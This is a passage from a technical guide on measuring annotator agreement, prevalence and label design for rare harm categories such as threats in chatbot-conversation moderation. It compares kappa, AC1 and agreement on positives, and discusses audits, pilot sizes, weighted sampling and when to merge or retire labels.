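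If the two annotators had given the label to one fewer conversation in common, they would have disagreed about six, and kappa would be 0.40. With one more in common, it would be 0.80. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* sets out a widely used scale by Landis and Koch, on which 0.40 is "fair" agreement, 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.80 is "substantial", so a difference of one conversation changes the rating. Landis and Koch acknowledged that their boundaries were arbitrary.

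Kappa and agreement on positives are the same here, at 0.60, because the label is so rare. Carpentier, Combescure and colleagues (2017), in *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments*, proved that kappa approaches agreement on positives as the number of shared negatives grows. They studied body scans, where radiologists report lesions but don't list every healthy spot. In scans of 84 children, two radiologists agreed on 173 lesions and disagreed on 76. Kappa was 0.789 assuming each child had 17 places where a lesion could appear, 0.815 assuming 95, and 0.820 assuming an unlimited number. For a label like threats, the company can report either measure, and agreement on positives is easier to explain.

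A coarser question can make annotators look more consistent than they are. When the researchers asked only whether each radiologist had found any lesion in a child, kappa for the same scans rose to 0.919, because two radiologists could agree about a child while pointing at different lesions. Two annotators can likewise agree that a conversation is hateful when only one of them has noticed the threat. The company should therefore calculate agreement for the threat label itself as well as for its heading.

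A kappa of 0.60 based on seven marked conversations is also very uncertain. Carpentier and colleagues' formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.87. To narrow it to about 0.1 either way, the company would need around 90 marked conversations. To find that many, two people would each have to read about 130,000 conversations, more than twice the whole budget.

Testing agreement on an enriched sample is much cheaper, but kappa depends on how common the label is in the sample. Suppose two annotators each recognise 60% of threats and wrongly mark 27 in every 100,000 harmless conversations, as in the running example, and make their mistakes independently. Their kappa would be 0.24 in ordinary traffic and 0.57 in a sample where 10% of conversations are threats, although they are equally accurate in both. The company can use an enriched sample to compare two versions of a definition, but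 it should not quote that kappa as the label's reliability in ordinary traffic.

### The dispute over Gwet's AC1

Many researchers dislike kappa because it can be low when raw agreement is high. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, call this a paradox and compare several measures meant to avoid it. The best known is AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed. It has the same form as kappa but replaces expected agreement with:

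2π(1 − π)

Here π is the average share of items that the two annotators mark. Kappa corrects for chance as if annotators guess on every item, while Gwet assumed that they guess on some items and are certain about the rest. His assumption is more realistic. As *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* points out, two experts may agree that most cases belong to the common category because they recognize those cases correctly, but kappa treats this agreement as chance.

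In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which Gwet co-wrote, pairs of clinicians agreed on 88% to 100% of diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder. For the pair with the lowest kappa, 0.565, AC1 was 0.757. The paper argues that clinicians need a measure consistent with such high raw agreement.

For a label as rare as threats, however, AC1 is close to 1 whatever the annotators do:

| Conversations both marked, out of five each | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
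|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 99.98% | 0.80 | 0.9998 |
| 3 | 99.96% | 0.60 | 0.9996 |
| 2 | 99.94% | 0.40 | 0.9994 |
| 0 | 99.90% | 0.00 | 0.9990 |

In the last row, the annotators never agree on a threat, but AC1 is still 0.999. Vach and Gerke (2023) explain in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that the quantity Gwet subtracts equals the *disagreement* that two independent annotators would produce. This quantity shrinks towards zero as a label becomes rarer, so AC1 can approach 1 even when the annotators' answers are unrelated. Vach and Gerke also object to judging AC1 by the Landis and Koch scale, which was designed for kappa.

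The best evidence for AC1 comes from an experiment with known answers. In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) had more than 300 people judge the lengths of bars on a screen, then grouped their answers into 384 two-rater sessions of 100 items each. Two people who are both guessing should agree on a wrong answer as often as on a right one, so the researchers estimated lucky agreement as twice the number of shared mistakes. They subtracted this from raw agreement to get "true" reliability. When 99% of items belonged to one category, true reliability averaged 0.56, AC1 0.62 and kappa 0.04. Across all the sessions, raw agreement predicted true reliability better than any of the chance-corrected measures.

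This result counts seriously against kappa as a summary of all the answers, but it doesn't help a company that cares about one rare category. Raw agreement in those lopsided sessions was 69%. If two people sort 100 items into two categories and disagree about 31, and only one item belongs to the rare category, nearly all their marks for that category must be wrong. A kappa near zero describes their handling of the rare category quite well, while a true reliability of 0.56 mostly reflects the other 99 items.

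Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend another measure, the B-statistic, which has the same weakness. In one of their examples, two raters each put five of 100 items in the less common category but agree on none of them. The B-statistic is 0.895 and kappa is −0.05. If the less common category were threats, kappa would be the more useful figure, although Shankar and Bangdiwala regard its low value as the anomaly.

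The company should therefore report agreement on positives along with the counts behind it: three items marked by both annotators, two marked only by the first, and two marked only by the second. If one annotator had marked many more items than the other, the counts would also show that this annotator has a lower decision threshold. Readers can calculate kappa or AC1 from the counts.

### Rare and common codes in Swiss general practice

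A study of medical records gives an idea of how agreement varies across a long list of codes. In *Developing and testing a framework for coding general practitioners' free-text diagnoses*, Wallnöfer, Burgstaller and colleagues (2024) wanted data to train software to code the notes that Swiss doctors type into patients' records. They limited their list to about 100 codes so that each would have enough examples. Two physicians then independently applied the final 105 codes to 26,980 lines of text from 3,000 patients.

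Raw agreement was above 98% for every code except "no diagnosis", where it was 93%. Raw agreement is a weak test of reliability for the rare codes. If each physician had used a code 30 times, but never for the same case, their raw agreement on it would still have been 99.8%.

Kappa distinguished better between the codes. It was at least 0.81 for 69 codes, between 0.61 and 0.80 for 28, and lower for the other eight. For 51 of the codes, at least one physician had used it 100 times or more. Of these 51, 37 also had a kappa of at least 0.81, and the researchers consider those 37 suitable for training software.

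By subtraction, 32 codes had a kappa of 0.81 or more even though neither physician used them as many as 100 times. High agreement was somewhat less common among the rarer codes (32 of 54) than among the more frequent ones (37 of 51), but rarity did not rule it out. The paper also states that the 20 least frequent codes all had a kappa of 0.600 or less, which can't be right if only eight codes were below 0.61.

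Agreement seems to have depended at least as much on how clearly a code was defined as on how often it came up. The physicians used "vitamin D deficiency" about 110 times each, with a kappa of 0.960, and the residual category "other diseases of the musculoskeletal system and connective tissue" about 760 times, with a kappa of 0.743. A doctor either writes down a vitamin deficiency or doesn't, while using the residual category requires judging whether a case belongs somewhere else. An explicit death threat is more like the vitamin deficiency, but labelling the message about Friday's service at the mosque takes judgement, as the residual category does.

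Even the rare codes in this study were common by the company's standards. A code as rare as threats would have appeared about eight times, too few to say much about kappa. Wallnöfer and colleagues also warn that agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two physicians can make the same mistake. If both annotators overlook the message about Friday's service, their labels still count as agreement.

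### What OpenAI's audits can show

To find shared mistakes, somebody more expert has to check the labels. Since a random selection would be nearly all harmless, Markov and colleagues had auditors check two small samples for each category:

1. Ten items that annotators had marked as belonging to the category, to catch false alarms.
2. Ten items to which the classifier gave a probability above 50%, to estimate recall.

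They treated the auditors' labels as correct and combined the annotators' precision and recall into one score, F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This is the same as agreement on positives, with the auditor as one of the two annotators. The team scored each category separately, so it could see which labels annotators were getting wrong and retrain them on those.

Ten items are enough to expose a badly misapplied label. If half of all marks for threats were wrong, the chance of an auditor confirming all ten would be about one in 1,000. But ten are too few to measure precision closely. If the auditor confirms eight, true precision could be from about 44% to 97%. Even if the auditor confirms all ten, as many as a quarter of all marks could be wrong. An annotator whose precision is 90% will get eight or fewer confirmed in about one audit in four, so one such result isn't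 a good reason to retrain anyone. Ten audits would give the company 100 items for each sample, enough to estimate a precision of 80% to within about eight points.

The recall figure has a worse problem, because the classifier selects the items used to measure it. If neither the annotators nor the classifier detects coded threats, none will be among the ten, and measured recall could still be perfect. Some of the ten will also be harmless, so the figure may depend on four or five real cases. Markov and colleagues describe it only as "an estimation on recall". For threats, the company also needs to use gold items and read a random sample.

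The audit is cheap. Checking 20 items for each of 20 labels means rereading 400 conversations, which takes just under seven hours at a minute each, though an auditor would cost more per hour than an annotator.

OpenAI also looked for mistakes in its training data by splitting the data in half, training a classifier on each half and using each classifier to score the other half. The team flagged items where the classifier's score conflicted with the existing label, then audited a random portion of them. If more than 30% were mislabelled, annotators relabelled all the flagged items. This can uncover threats that annotators missed, but if the data contains only 30 threats, each classifier has 15 to learn from and will probably flag many correct labels too.

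### How large a pilot has to be

A pilot can't test a label that never comes up. The chance that n random items include at least one case is:

1 − (1 − prevalence)^n

If 0.03% of conversations contain threats, a pilot of 2,000 has a 55% chance of containing none. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the company must read about 10,000. A single threat would show that threats occur in its traffic, but it is too small a sample to show whether annotators recognise them.

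If a sample contains no cases, the rule of three gives an upper limit on how common they could be. With 95% confidence, the true rate is no higher than:

3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the formula above. When n times the prevalence equals 3, the chance of seeing no cases is about 5%, so a higher prevalence would be hard to reconcile with a sample that contains none. The approximation is good for samples of more than 30. After a pilot of 2,000 items with no threats, the rate could still be 0.15%, or 1,500 threats in the full million, which is five times the actual number.

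According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators use the same rule when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such trials to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The question applies to annotators too. If they recognise only 60% of threats, the limit becomes 5 ÷ n, so if they mark no threats in 2,000 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 0.25%.

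Wallnöfer and colleagues tested their 115 draft codes on 2,800 lines of text, then merged or removed ten that were redundant or never came up. A code absent from those 2,800 lines could still apply to as many as 29 of the full 26,980. That was a reasonable loss for researchers who wanted frequent codes, but a company could lose its threat label if it removed labels that never came up in a test like this.

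Measuring prevalence takes far more cases than proving that the category exists. Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, describes how YouTube estimates the share of videos that violate its rules, and says that keeping the relative error within 20% requires roughly 100 positives. The standard error of a count is about its square root, so a count of 100 has a standard error of about 10 and a 95% margin of about 20. For YouTube's less frequently violated policies, most uniform random samples contained no violations.

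The company can't read enough random conversations to find 100 threats. It expects to find about 30 in a sample of 100,000, which would give a margin of error of about 36%. If it counted 30 threats in one such sample and 40 in the next, it couldn't tell whether threats had become more common or the second sample included more of them by chance.

### When most of the count is false alarms

The arithmetic so far assumes that every mark is right. Suppose instead that annotators catch 80% of threats and wrongly mark 0.1% of harmless conversations. In 100,000 conversations, they mark 24 of the 30 threats and about 100 harmless conversations. The apparent prevalence is 0.124%, about four times the true figure, and about four marks in five are wrong.

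A trend in threats would be hard to see in these figures. If the number of threats halved, the number of marks would fall by only 10%, from 124 to 112. A slight change in how annotators treat jokes could hide that drop.

An enriched test set won't reveal the problem either. If half the items in it were threats, the same annotators would have a precision of 99.9%.

Epidemiologists have a formula for this situation, the Rogan–Gladen correction, because screening tests for rare diseases produce the same excess of false positives. The apparent prevalence is the sum of correct marks and false alarms:

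apparent prevalence = recall × true prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − true prevalence)

Solving for the true prevalence gives:

true prevalence = (apparent prevalence − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

With the figures above, this is (0.124% − 0.1%) ÷ (80% − 0.1%), or 0.03%, which is correct.

However, the company has to know its false-alarm rate precisely. If it assumed a rate of 0.08%, it would estimate a prevalence of 0.055%, but if it assumed 0.12%, it would estimate 0.005%. Any rate above 0.124% would produce a negative estimate. An expert who checked annotators' answers on 10,000 harmless conversations would expect to find 10 false alarms, but anything from 4 to 17 would be unsurprising. The estimated false-alarm rate could therefore easily be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.17%, which is much too imprecise for the formula.

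For a label this rare, it is better to check the marks directly. Rereading all 124 at a minute each costs about $41 and leaves 24 confirmed threats. The company then divides by recall:

estimated threats = confirmed marks ÷ recall

Here the estimate is 24 ÷ 0.8, or 30. Errors in recall affect this estimate less. If the company measured 80% recall on 50 gold threats, true recall could plausibly be between 69% and 91%, which puts the estimate between 26 and 35, before allowing for chance in the sample of conversations. The greater risk is that the gold threats are easier to recognise than real ones, which would make the company overestimate recall and underestimate the number of threats.

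### Recovering prevalence from an enriched sample

An enriched sample can give a more precise estimate of prevalence for the same effort if the company knows each conversation's probability of being sampled. The company then weights each threat by one divided by that probability. If annotators read one in 20 conversations from a group, each threat they find there counts as 20.

Suppose a classifier gives a high score to 10,000 of the million conversations. Annotators read half of these and one in 20 of the rest, and for simplicity they recognise every threat:

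| Classifier's score | Conversations | Share read | Threats found | Estimated threats |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 10,000 | 1 in 2 | 90 | 180 |
| Low | 990,000 | 1 in 20 | 6 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | – | 96 | 300 |

The weighted total of 300 gives the right prevalence, 0.03%. Without weights, the company would divide 96 threats by the 54,500 conversations that annotators read and get 0.18%, nearly six times the correct figure.

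The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 17%, compared with 24% for a simple random sample of the same size. Almost all the remaining error comes from the six threats with low scores, because each adds 20 to the estimate, while each threat with a high score adds two. If annotators had found no threats with low scores, the estimate would have been 180, but by the rule of three there could still have been as many as 60 more threats among the low scores.

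Statisticians call such weighted sums Hansen–Hurwitz estimators when the same item can be drawn more than once and Horvitz–Thompson estimators when it can't. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) builds on both and mentions that Meta has released software for combining a model's scores with this kind of sampling. Threats found through a keyword search or a user's complaint have no known probability of selection, so the company must leave them out of the estimate.

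In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) tested a version with more groups on 1.7 million online comments. They grouped the comments by classifier score, had annotators label a small pilot sample from each group, and then assigned the remaining labels to the groups with the most uncertainty after the pilot. In a simulation that estimated a prevalence of 4.1% to within 20%, the best design needed about half as many labels as random sampling. Adding more groups did not help when the category was rarer, because each group then had too few labels.

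A poor classifier makes this method less efficient but doesn't bias the result, as long as people supply the final labels. Wei and colleagues insist on human labels for that reason. If a language model does the labelling, its misses and false alarms affect the estimate, and the company has to correct for them as it would for a human annotator's errors.

### How companies report prevalence

According to Wei and colleagues, only Facebook, YouTube and Snap published prevalence figures in 2024. Facebook samples content that people have seen and labels it to find how much breaks the rules. This measures exposure, so a hateful post with a million views counts for far more than one that nobody read. Other platforms published only the number of posts they had acted on, which can rise because there is more hate speech or because moderators have become stricter.

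The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. The literal percentage of correct decisions would be nearly worthless. Wei and colleagues built a ten-keyword filter that correctly classified nearly 95% of comments but removed only 33% of the toxic ones. They argue that regulators should interpret "accuracy" as precision and recall. A platform that knows its prevalence can calculate recall by dividing the number of violations it removed by the estimated total number of violations.

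Chatbot companies have published a few similar estimates. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported work with more than 170 mental health experts. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of emergencies related to psychosis or mania. That is 700 per million weekly users and 100 per million messages. The company in the running example counts conversations, so it would have to convert the units before comparing its own rate with either figure.

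When a property is this rare, even a low false-alarm rate can greatly inflate the estimate of how often it occurs. A detector that wrongly flagged one message in 10,000 would produce an estimate of 0.01% even if no user were in distress.

OpenAI also tests how its models respond in such conversations, but the results do not measure prevalence. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the test cases are deliberately hard and built around situations that earlier models handled badly, so the error rates do not represent average traffic. Weighting the results could not recover that average either, because the test cases were not drawn from traffic with known probabilities.

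## Merging, splitting and retiring labels after a pilot

After a pilot, annotators will have rarely used some labels and disagreed about others. Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) dropped five such labels after their pilots for *GoEmotions*, a dataset of 58,000 Reddit comments labelled by emotion, and added six others. Losing a rare emotion does little damage, but a company that pruned its list of harms this way would probably lose the label for threats.

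Rare use and poor agreement are also separate problems. In the final emotion data, annotators seldom chose "fear" but agreed on it fairly well, and they agreed less on "annoyance", which they chose often. A company should find out why a label is weak before deciding what to do with it.

### Why a label is weak

Annotators may leave a label unused because the harm is absent, because the sample was too small to contain it, because they overlooked it, or because they didn't understand the definition. Suppose the company in the running example spends 20,000 of its passes on a pilot, in which two people read each of 10,000 random conversations. It should show all 20 labels without gates, since a gate can make a label look unused when annotators simply never saw it. For each weak label, it can then do three things:

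1. Mix about 20 gold items into the annotators' ordinary work and count the misses.
2. Show each annotator the items they missed, along with some harmless ones, and ask directly whether the label applies.
3. If annotators did well on the gold items, spend a fixed amount of time searching the traffic for real cases.

| Result | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators recognise the gold items, but the search finds no real cases | The harm is absent or extremely rare | Keep the label if a single case would be serious |
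| Annotators recognise the gold items, and the search finds real cases | The sample was too small | Search for more examples |
| Annotators miss gold items at work but recognise them when asked directly | They overlooked the harm | Retrain them or change the screen |
| Annotators still disagree when asked directly | The definition is unclear | Redefine the label |

Having ten annotators read the gold items for one label costs about $107. The harmless items in the second step matter because annotators who see only their own misses will soon learn to answer "yes". A label can also have several problems at once. In a pilot of this size, the company should expect only about three threats, and annotators may well miss one of them.

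Annotators may find nothing in the pilot data that fits the label for weapons of mass killing. If they recognise the gold items and a week of searching also finds nothing, the company should still keep the label so that it can record a case if one appears. The International Classification of Diseases keeps a code for smallpox for the same reason.

An unclear definition is easy to mistake for poor work by annotators or models. Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, tested models on seven categories of harm. The "harmful advice" category covered bad medical, legal and financial advice, as well as other harmful content phrased as advice. Every model did badly on it, from a network with 4 million parameters to a guard model with 8 billion, and recall was only about 14%. The models mostly labelled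 these texts as safe or as illicit acts. The researchers blamed the definition, and they propose limiting the category to specialised advice and moving advice on how to commit an act to the category for that act.

The shared failure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the small models learned from the 8-billion-parameter model's labels and may repeat its mistakes. That model's category for advice was also narrower than the definition, so its labels probably included few examples of the other advice the definition covers. But this too is a mismatch between the definition and the training data, and a narrower definition would reduce it.

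Clearer rules can improve agreement without changing the list of labels. Vikström, Skånér and colleagues (2007), in *Mapping the categories of the Swedish primary health care version of ICD-10*, had two coders independently match 972 diagnostic categories to concepts in SNOMED CT, a much larger medical vocabulary. They worked through three random sets and wrote new rules after each of the first two. The coders chose the same concept for 69% of the first set and 83% of the last, though practice may explain some of the improvement.

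### Whether merging helps

If clearer definitions don't help, the company can consider merging two labels. This works when annotators confuse the labels with each other, but not when they disagree about whether either one applies. The company can tell from the annotations it already has which is happening.

Suppose two annotators read an enriched sample, using one label for praise of hate groups and another for praise of violent attacks. They both choose the hate-group label for ten conversations and the attack label for eight. They choose different labels for another 18, and only one of them applies a label to a further eight. If the disagreements split evenly between the labels, agreement on positives is 0.48 for the hate-group label and 0.42 for the attack label. Merging the labels raises it to 0.90. But if only one annotator had applied a label to those 18 conversations, agreement would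 be 0.61 and 0.55 for the separate labels and 0.58 for the merged one, so merging wouldn't help.

A higher score after merging can be misleading. When Demszky and colleagues trained a classifier on all 27 emotions plus "neutral", it averaged 0.46 on a measure that combines precision and recall. The average was 0.64 with six broad emotions and 0.69 with three kinds of sentiment. The classifier tended to confuse rare emotions with common ones, such as grief with sadness, and this no longer counts as a mistake once both have the same label. It had scored zero on grief alone. The broad category for sadness scored 0.59, but we can't tell from that figure whether the classifier now recognises grief, because the category also includes remorse, which had scored 0.66 by itself.

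Merged categories can also be harder to interpret. In the Swedish study, 361 of the categories were clusters of several diagnoses, including "Nutritional deficiency, unspecified", which combined 20. The coders agreed on 68% of the clusters and 82% of the single-diagnosis categories. Annotators reading conversations might not have the same difficulty, because the coders were matching categories to concepts rather than diagnosing patients, and a mixed cluster may have no single equivalent concept. But the names of merged categories can also be ambiguous. Under the classification's rules, "and" in "Blindness and low vision" means "or". A company that creates a label for "hate speech and discrimination" should state whether a conversation has to contain both.

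Mo and colleagues cut GuardZoo's intermediate list of 19 categories to 15 by merging some that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination. They give no measurements from before and after, so it is unclear whether merging them improved anything.

Labels that often appear together may still require different responses. One GuardZoo example, a coercive, sexualised story about a teenage girl, has labels for child abuse, sexual content and unethical behaviour. If a company merged the first two because they overlap, it could no longer search for the cases it has a legal duty to report. Mo and colleagues kept child abuse as a separate label, even though only 70 conversations had that label alone, or 0.66% of the unsafe conversations with a single label.

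Cruz Filho and colleagues merged hazards for a different reason, to give each category enough training examples, but they didn't test a version with all 12 AILuminate hazards. On a balanced test, the five models with published results for each category scored between 0.61 and 0.78 on the merged category for violence and weapons, but between 0.37 and 0.42 on the one for private and confidential information. Self-harm, which was left unmerged, had the fewest training examples, about 1,300, yet the models scored between 0.54 and 0.68 on it.

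A company can also compensate for scarce examples by giving them more weight in training. Cruz Filho and colleagues multiplied the weight of each positive example by:

√(number of negatives ÷ number of positives)

They capped the weight at 12. For a label with 30 positives in 100,000 conversations, the formula gives about 58, so the cap would apply. When they removed the weighting from one small model, its score for self-harm fell from 0.57 to 0.20. Weighting takes no annotation time, so the company should try it before merging a label for lack of examples. However, it tends to increase false alarms, and in that model it raised them from 9% to 17% of harmless prompts.

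### Single and grouped terms in drug safety

Drug regulators have studied a similar problem for years. They collect reports of suspected side effects, code each reaction with a term from a medical dictionary called MedDRA, and look for reactions reported unusually often with one drug. *A case report*, a paper on grouping such terms, explains that precise coding requires many specific terms, but that the statistics for each term rely on sparse data if nothing connects the terms.

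Grouping can strengthen a warning signal or hide it. Suppose a drug has six reports of a reaction when only one would be expected. If the six reports are spread over three terms for the same condition, combining the terms reveals the problem. But if an analyst adds the reaction to a broad group that has 54 other reports, as expected, the total is 60 against an expected 55, and the excess is much harder to detect.

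The evidence mostly favours single terms over broad groups. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) states that none of the dictionary's formal groupings has proved better than single terms for finding signals. *How to interact with medical terminologies?* mentions experiments in which grouping increased the number of signals but did not necessarily reveal them sooner, perhaps because the groups were too large. Ready-made groups can also include irrelevant terms. *The Development and Use of Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries*, which describes groupings made for the US drug regulator, notes that the standard groups containing terms for abdominal pain also contain hiccups and breath odour.

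The European Medicines Agency makes an exception for terms that are effectively synonyms, meaning that someone reporting a single patient, without a specialist's evaluation, couldn't necessarily decide which to use. This is a good test for harm labels too. An annotator who reads a message praising a neo-Nazi for attacking a synagogue has no good way to choose between "praise for hate groups" and "praise for attacks".

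A newer method lets a rare term borrow evidence from similar ones without merging them. Haguinet, Painter and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Similarity‐Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events*, measure how strongly a drug is associated with each related reaction, then average the results. In its simplest form, the average gives each related reaction this weight:

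weight = similarity to the reaction of interest ÷ variance of the estimate

A close relative with plenty of reports therefore counts most. The method combines this average with the reports for the reaction itself and relies less on the relatives if their reports disagree with the reaction's own.

The researchers tested the method on 69 drugs, using American reports from 2015 to 2019 and later additions to the drugs' official safety information. It detected true signals more than five months earlier than single-term analysis did. It also found 57.0% of the known reactions, compared with 50.1% for single-term analysis, but its precision was lower, at 14.5% compared with 16.1%. With a stricter threshold that raised precision to 16.4%, it found only 51.4% of the reactions, so most of the extra detections came from accepting more false alarms. The gain in speed is more impressive and suggests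 that a company could watch for a rise in threats by also monitoring related labels, while still counting threats separately.

### When a severe harm joins a mild one

Merging two labels does the most damage when one is both rarer and more serious than the other. Cruz Filho and colleagues put child sexual abuse material in the same category as adult sexual content. Their definition requires maximum severity for the abuse material, but the classifier produces one score for the whole category.

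A classifier can score well on a whole category while missing every serious case in it. Suppose 1,500 conversations have sexual content and ten of them involve children. A classifier that found 95% of the adult cases and none of the ten involving children would still have an overall recall of 94%.

Researchers call this hidden stratification. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), a system for reading X-rays did far worse on patients without a chest drain than its overall results suggested. A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert as treatment, so a patient without one may have a problem that nobody has noticed yet. The paper treats a similar gap for degenerative bone and joint disease as much less important, because that disease is rarely an unexpected or significant finding.

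*No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) explains how training can cause the problem. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples, so a classifier can do well while neglecting a small subclass. An alternative, group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the error of whichever subclass does worst:

robust risk = the largest average loss in any subclass

The paper proves that, for a simple linear classifier on one constructed set of examples, ordinary training's accuracy on the worst subclass falls towards zero as the share of rare subclasses approaches zero, while robust training's accuracy approaches 100%. The gap may be smaller on real data, and neither method can separate two subclasses that look identical to the classifier.

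This form of robust training requires a subclass label for every training example, so a company that merges threats into hateful language before annotation can't use it. Merging stored labels takes a few minutes, but splitting a label requires somebody to reread the conversations. A company that is unsure whether to merge labels should therefore merge them only in its reports and leave the stored data unchanged.

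### How ICD-11 changes

*Revision process for the International statistical classification of diseases* (White, Kita and colleagues, 2026) describes how the World Health Organization changes ICD-11. Anyone can propose a change on a public website. Staff check that the proposal is complete, and a 22-member committee judges whether it is medically sound and publishes a summary of its recommendation. A second committee then considers the effect on statistics and decides whether a new entry should appear in the main coding list or only in the underlying database.

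Between 2021 and 2025 the medical committee reviewed 256 proposals and recommended 69% of them, often with modifications. It accepted 65% of proposed additions and 77% of proposed deletions, which were mainly of obsolete entries. It accepted proposals from patient groups and individual doctors about as often as those from official bodies. White and colleagues conclude that the process works adequately, but they were auditing their own procedure, and we can't tell from acceptance rates whether the decisions were right.

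A deleted entry stays in the database as a searchable historical term. "Causalgia", an old name for a kind of chronic pain that an American doctor described in soldiers with gunshot wounds during the Civil War, had its own code until the committee made it a synonym for a type of complex regional pain syndrome. A doctor who searches for the old name can still find the current entry. Specialists agreed on their approach at a workshop in 2019, the committee discussed it in October 2021, and the change appeared in the 2022 update.

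Decisions took 13.8 months on average. That may be acceptable for diseases, since countries need stable statistics, but it is far too slow for a new code word used in threats. The company could add the code word to its stored definitions the same day and change the annotators' screen only once a quarter. It could also divide the work as the committees do, with one person judging whether a proposed harm is real and distinct, and another judging whether annotators need to see it. The committee accepted 81 additions but only 44 deletions, and a screen that grew like this would soon be too long.

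### Version numbers, mapping tables and broken trends

Each stored label should include the version of the label list that the annotator used. A new name or a corrected spelling needs only a minor version number, such as 1.1, because the same conversations still qualify. For example, monkeypox was renamed mpox in ICD-11 in 2023, but the new name refers to the same disease. If a new definition changes which conversations qualify, the list needs a major version number, such as 2.0.

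The company also needs a mapping table that tells people how to convert old labels:

| Change | What to do with the old labels |
|---|---|
| New name | Convert them automatically |
| Two labels merged | Convert them automatically, and count a conversation with both labels once |
| One label split | Reread the conversations with the old label |
| Wider definition | Search for cases that nobody marked under the old definition |
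| Label retired | Keep the old marks and record which label, if any, now covers these cases |

Some labels will have no equivalent. Cruz Filho and colleagues excluded 441 of their 6,802 test items from the results because the original labels fitted none of the seven categories. They also did not measure how well the converted labels matched people's judgement, so errors in the mapping could have affected every score.

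The cost of relabelling depends on the change. If the company splits its label for hateful language, it can spend about $57 to reread the 170 conversations that should carry the label. A wider definition may apply to conversations that nobody marked, and rereading all 100,000 at a minute each would cost about $33,000. It would be cheaper to have a model read the full million conversations for $1,000 and have people check the ones it marks. A full pass takes longer, at 96 seconds per conversation, so settling GuardZoo's 12,327 disputed conversations would cost about $6,600.

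A new definition can also make a harm seem more common when its frequency hasn't changed. Suppose the company extends its definition of threats to include veiled warnings, and the next count is higher. It can measure the effect of the new definition by applying both versions to the same conversations. If it finds 30 threats under the old version and the same 30 plus 15 more under the new one, it can multiply its earlier counts by 1.5 to compare them with later ones. With so few cases, the true ratio could be from about 1.3 to 1.9, so any chart should also show a break where the definition changed.

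### Decisions for six labels

The table below shows what the company might decide after its pilot. Each count is the number of conversations that at least one of the two readers marked. The agreement figures come from enriched samples because the random conversations contain too few cases.

| Label | Marked in 10,000 | Agreement on positives | Response to a true case | Decision | Reason |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|---|
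| Threats against a group | 2 | 0.60 | Call someone now | Keep on every screen | The sample was too small, and annotators overlooked some gold threats |
| Praise for hate groups | 14 | 0.48 | Specialist this week | Merge with praise for attacks | Annotators confuse the two, and the response is the same |
| Praise for attacks | 11 | 0.42 | Specialist this week | Merge with praise for hate groups | Agreement on the merged label is 0.90 |
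| Drug dealing | 60 | 0.86 | Count it | Move to a second stage | Annotators who notice it nearly always mark crime as well |
| Illegal sexual acts between adults | 4 | 0.70 | Count it | Hide but store | The label for adult sexual content covers the same cases |
| Stalking | 9 | 0.20 | Specialist this week | Retire | Experts disagree too, because one conversation rarely shows repeated behaviour |

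The company should keep the label for threats for now, even though the counts alone would make it the first one to delete. It should search for more examples and retrain its annotators, then measure agreement again. The merged label's count should include each conversation only once, so if three conversations had both of the original labels, the new count is 14 + 11 − 3 = 22.

Moving drug dealing to a second stage saves about $510 over the remaining 80,000 passes. Even if the question about crime filtered out a tenth of the drug-dealing cases, the count would still be useful as long as that share stayed steady. Losing a tenth of the threats would be much harder to justify.

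Stalking can be very serious, but annotators can't label it if they can't see it. Requests to find a person's home address can go under exposing private information, and abusive messages can go under bullying. Somebody should reread the nine marked conversations, which would take about nine minutes, and send any that look dangerous to a specialist. If the company later lets annotators see several conversations from the same user, it can restore the label with its old identifier.
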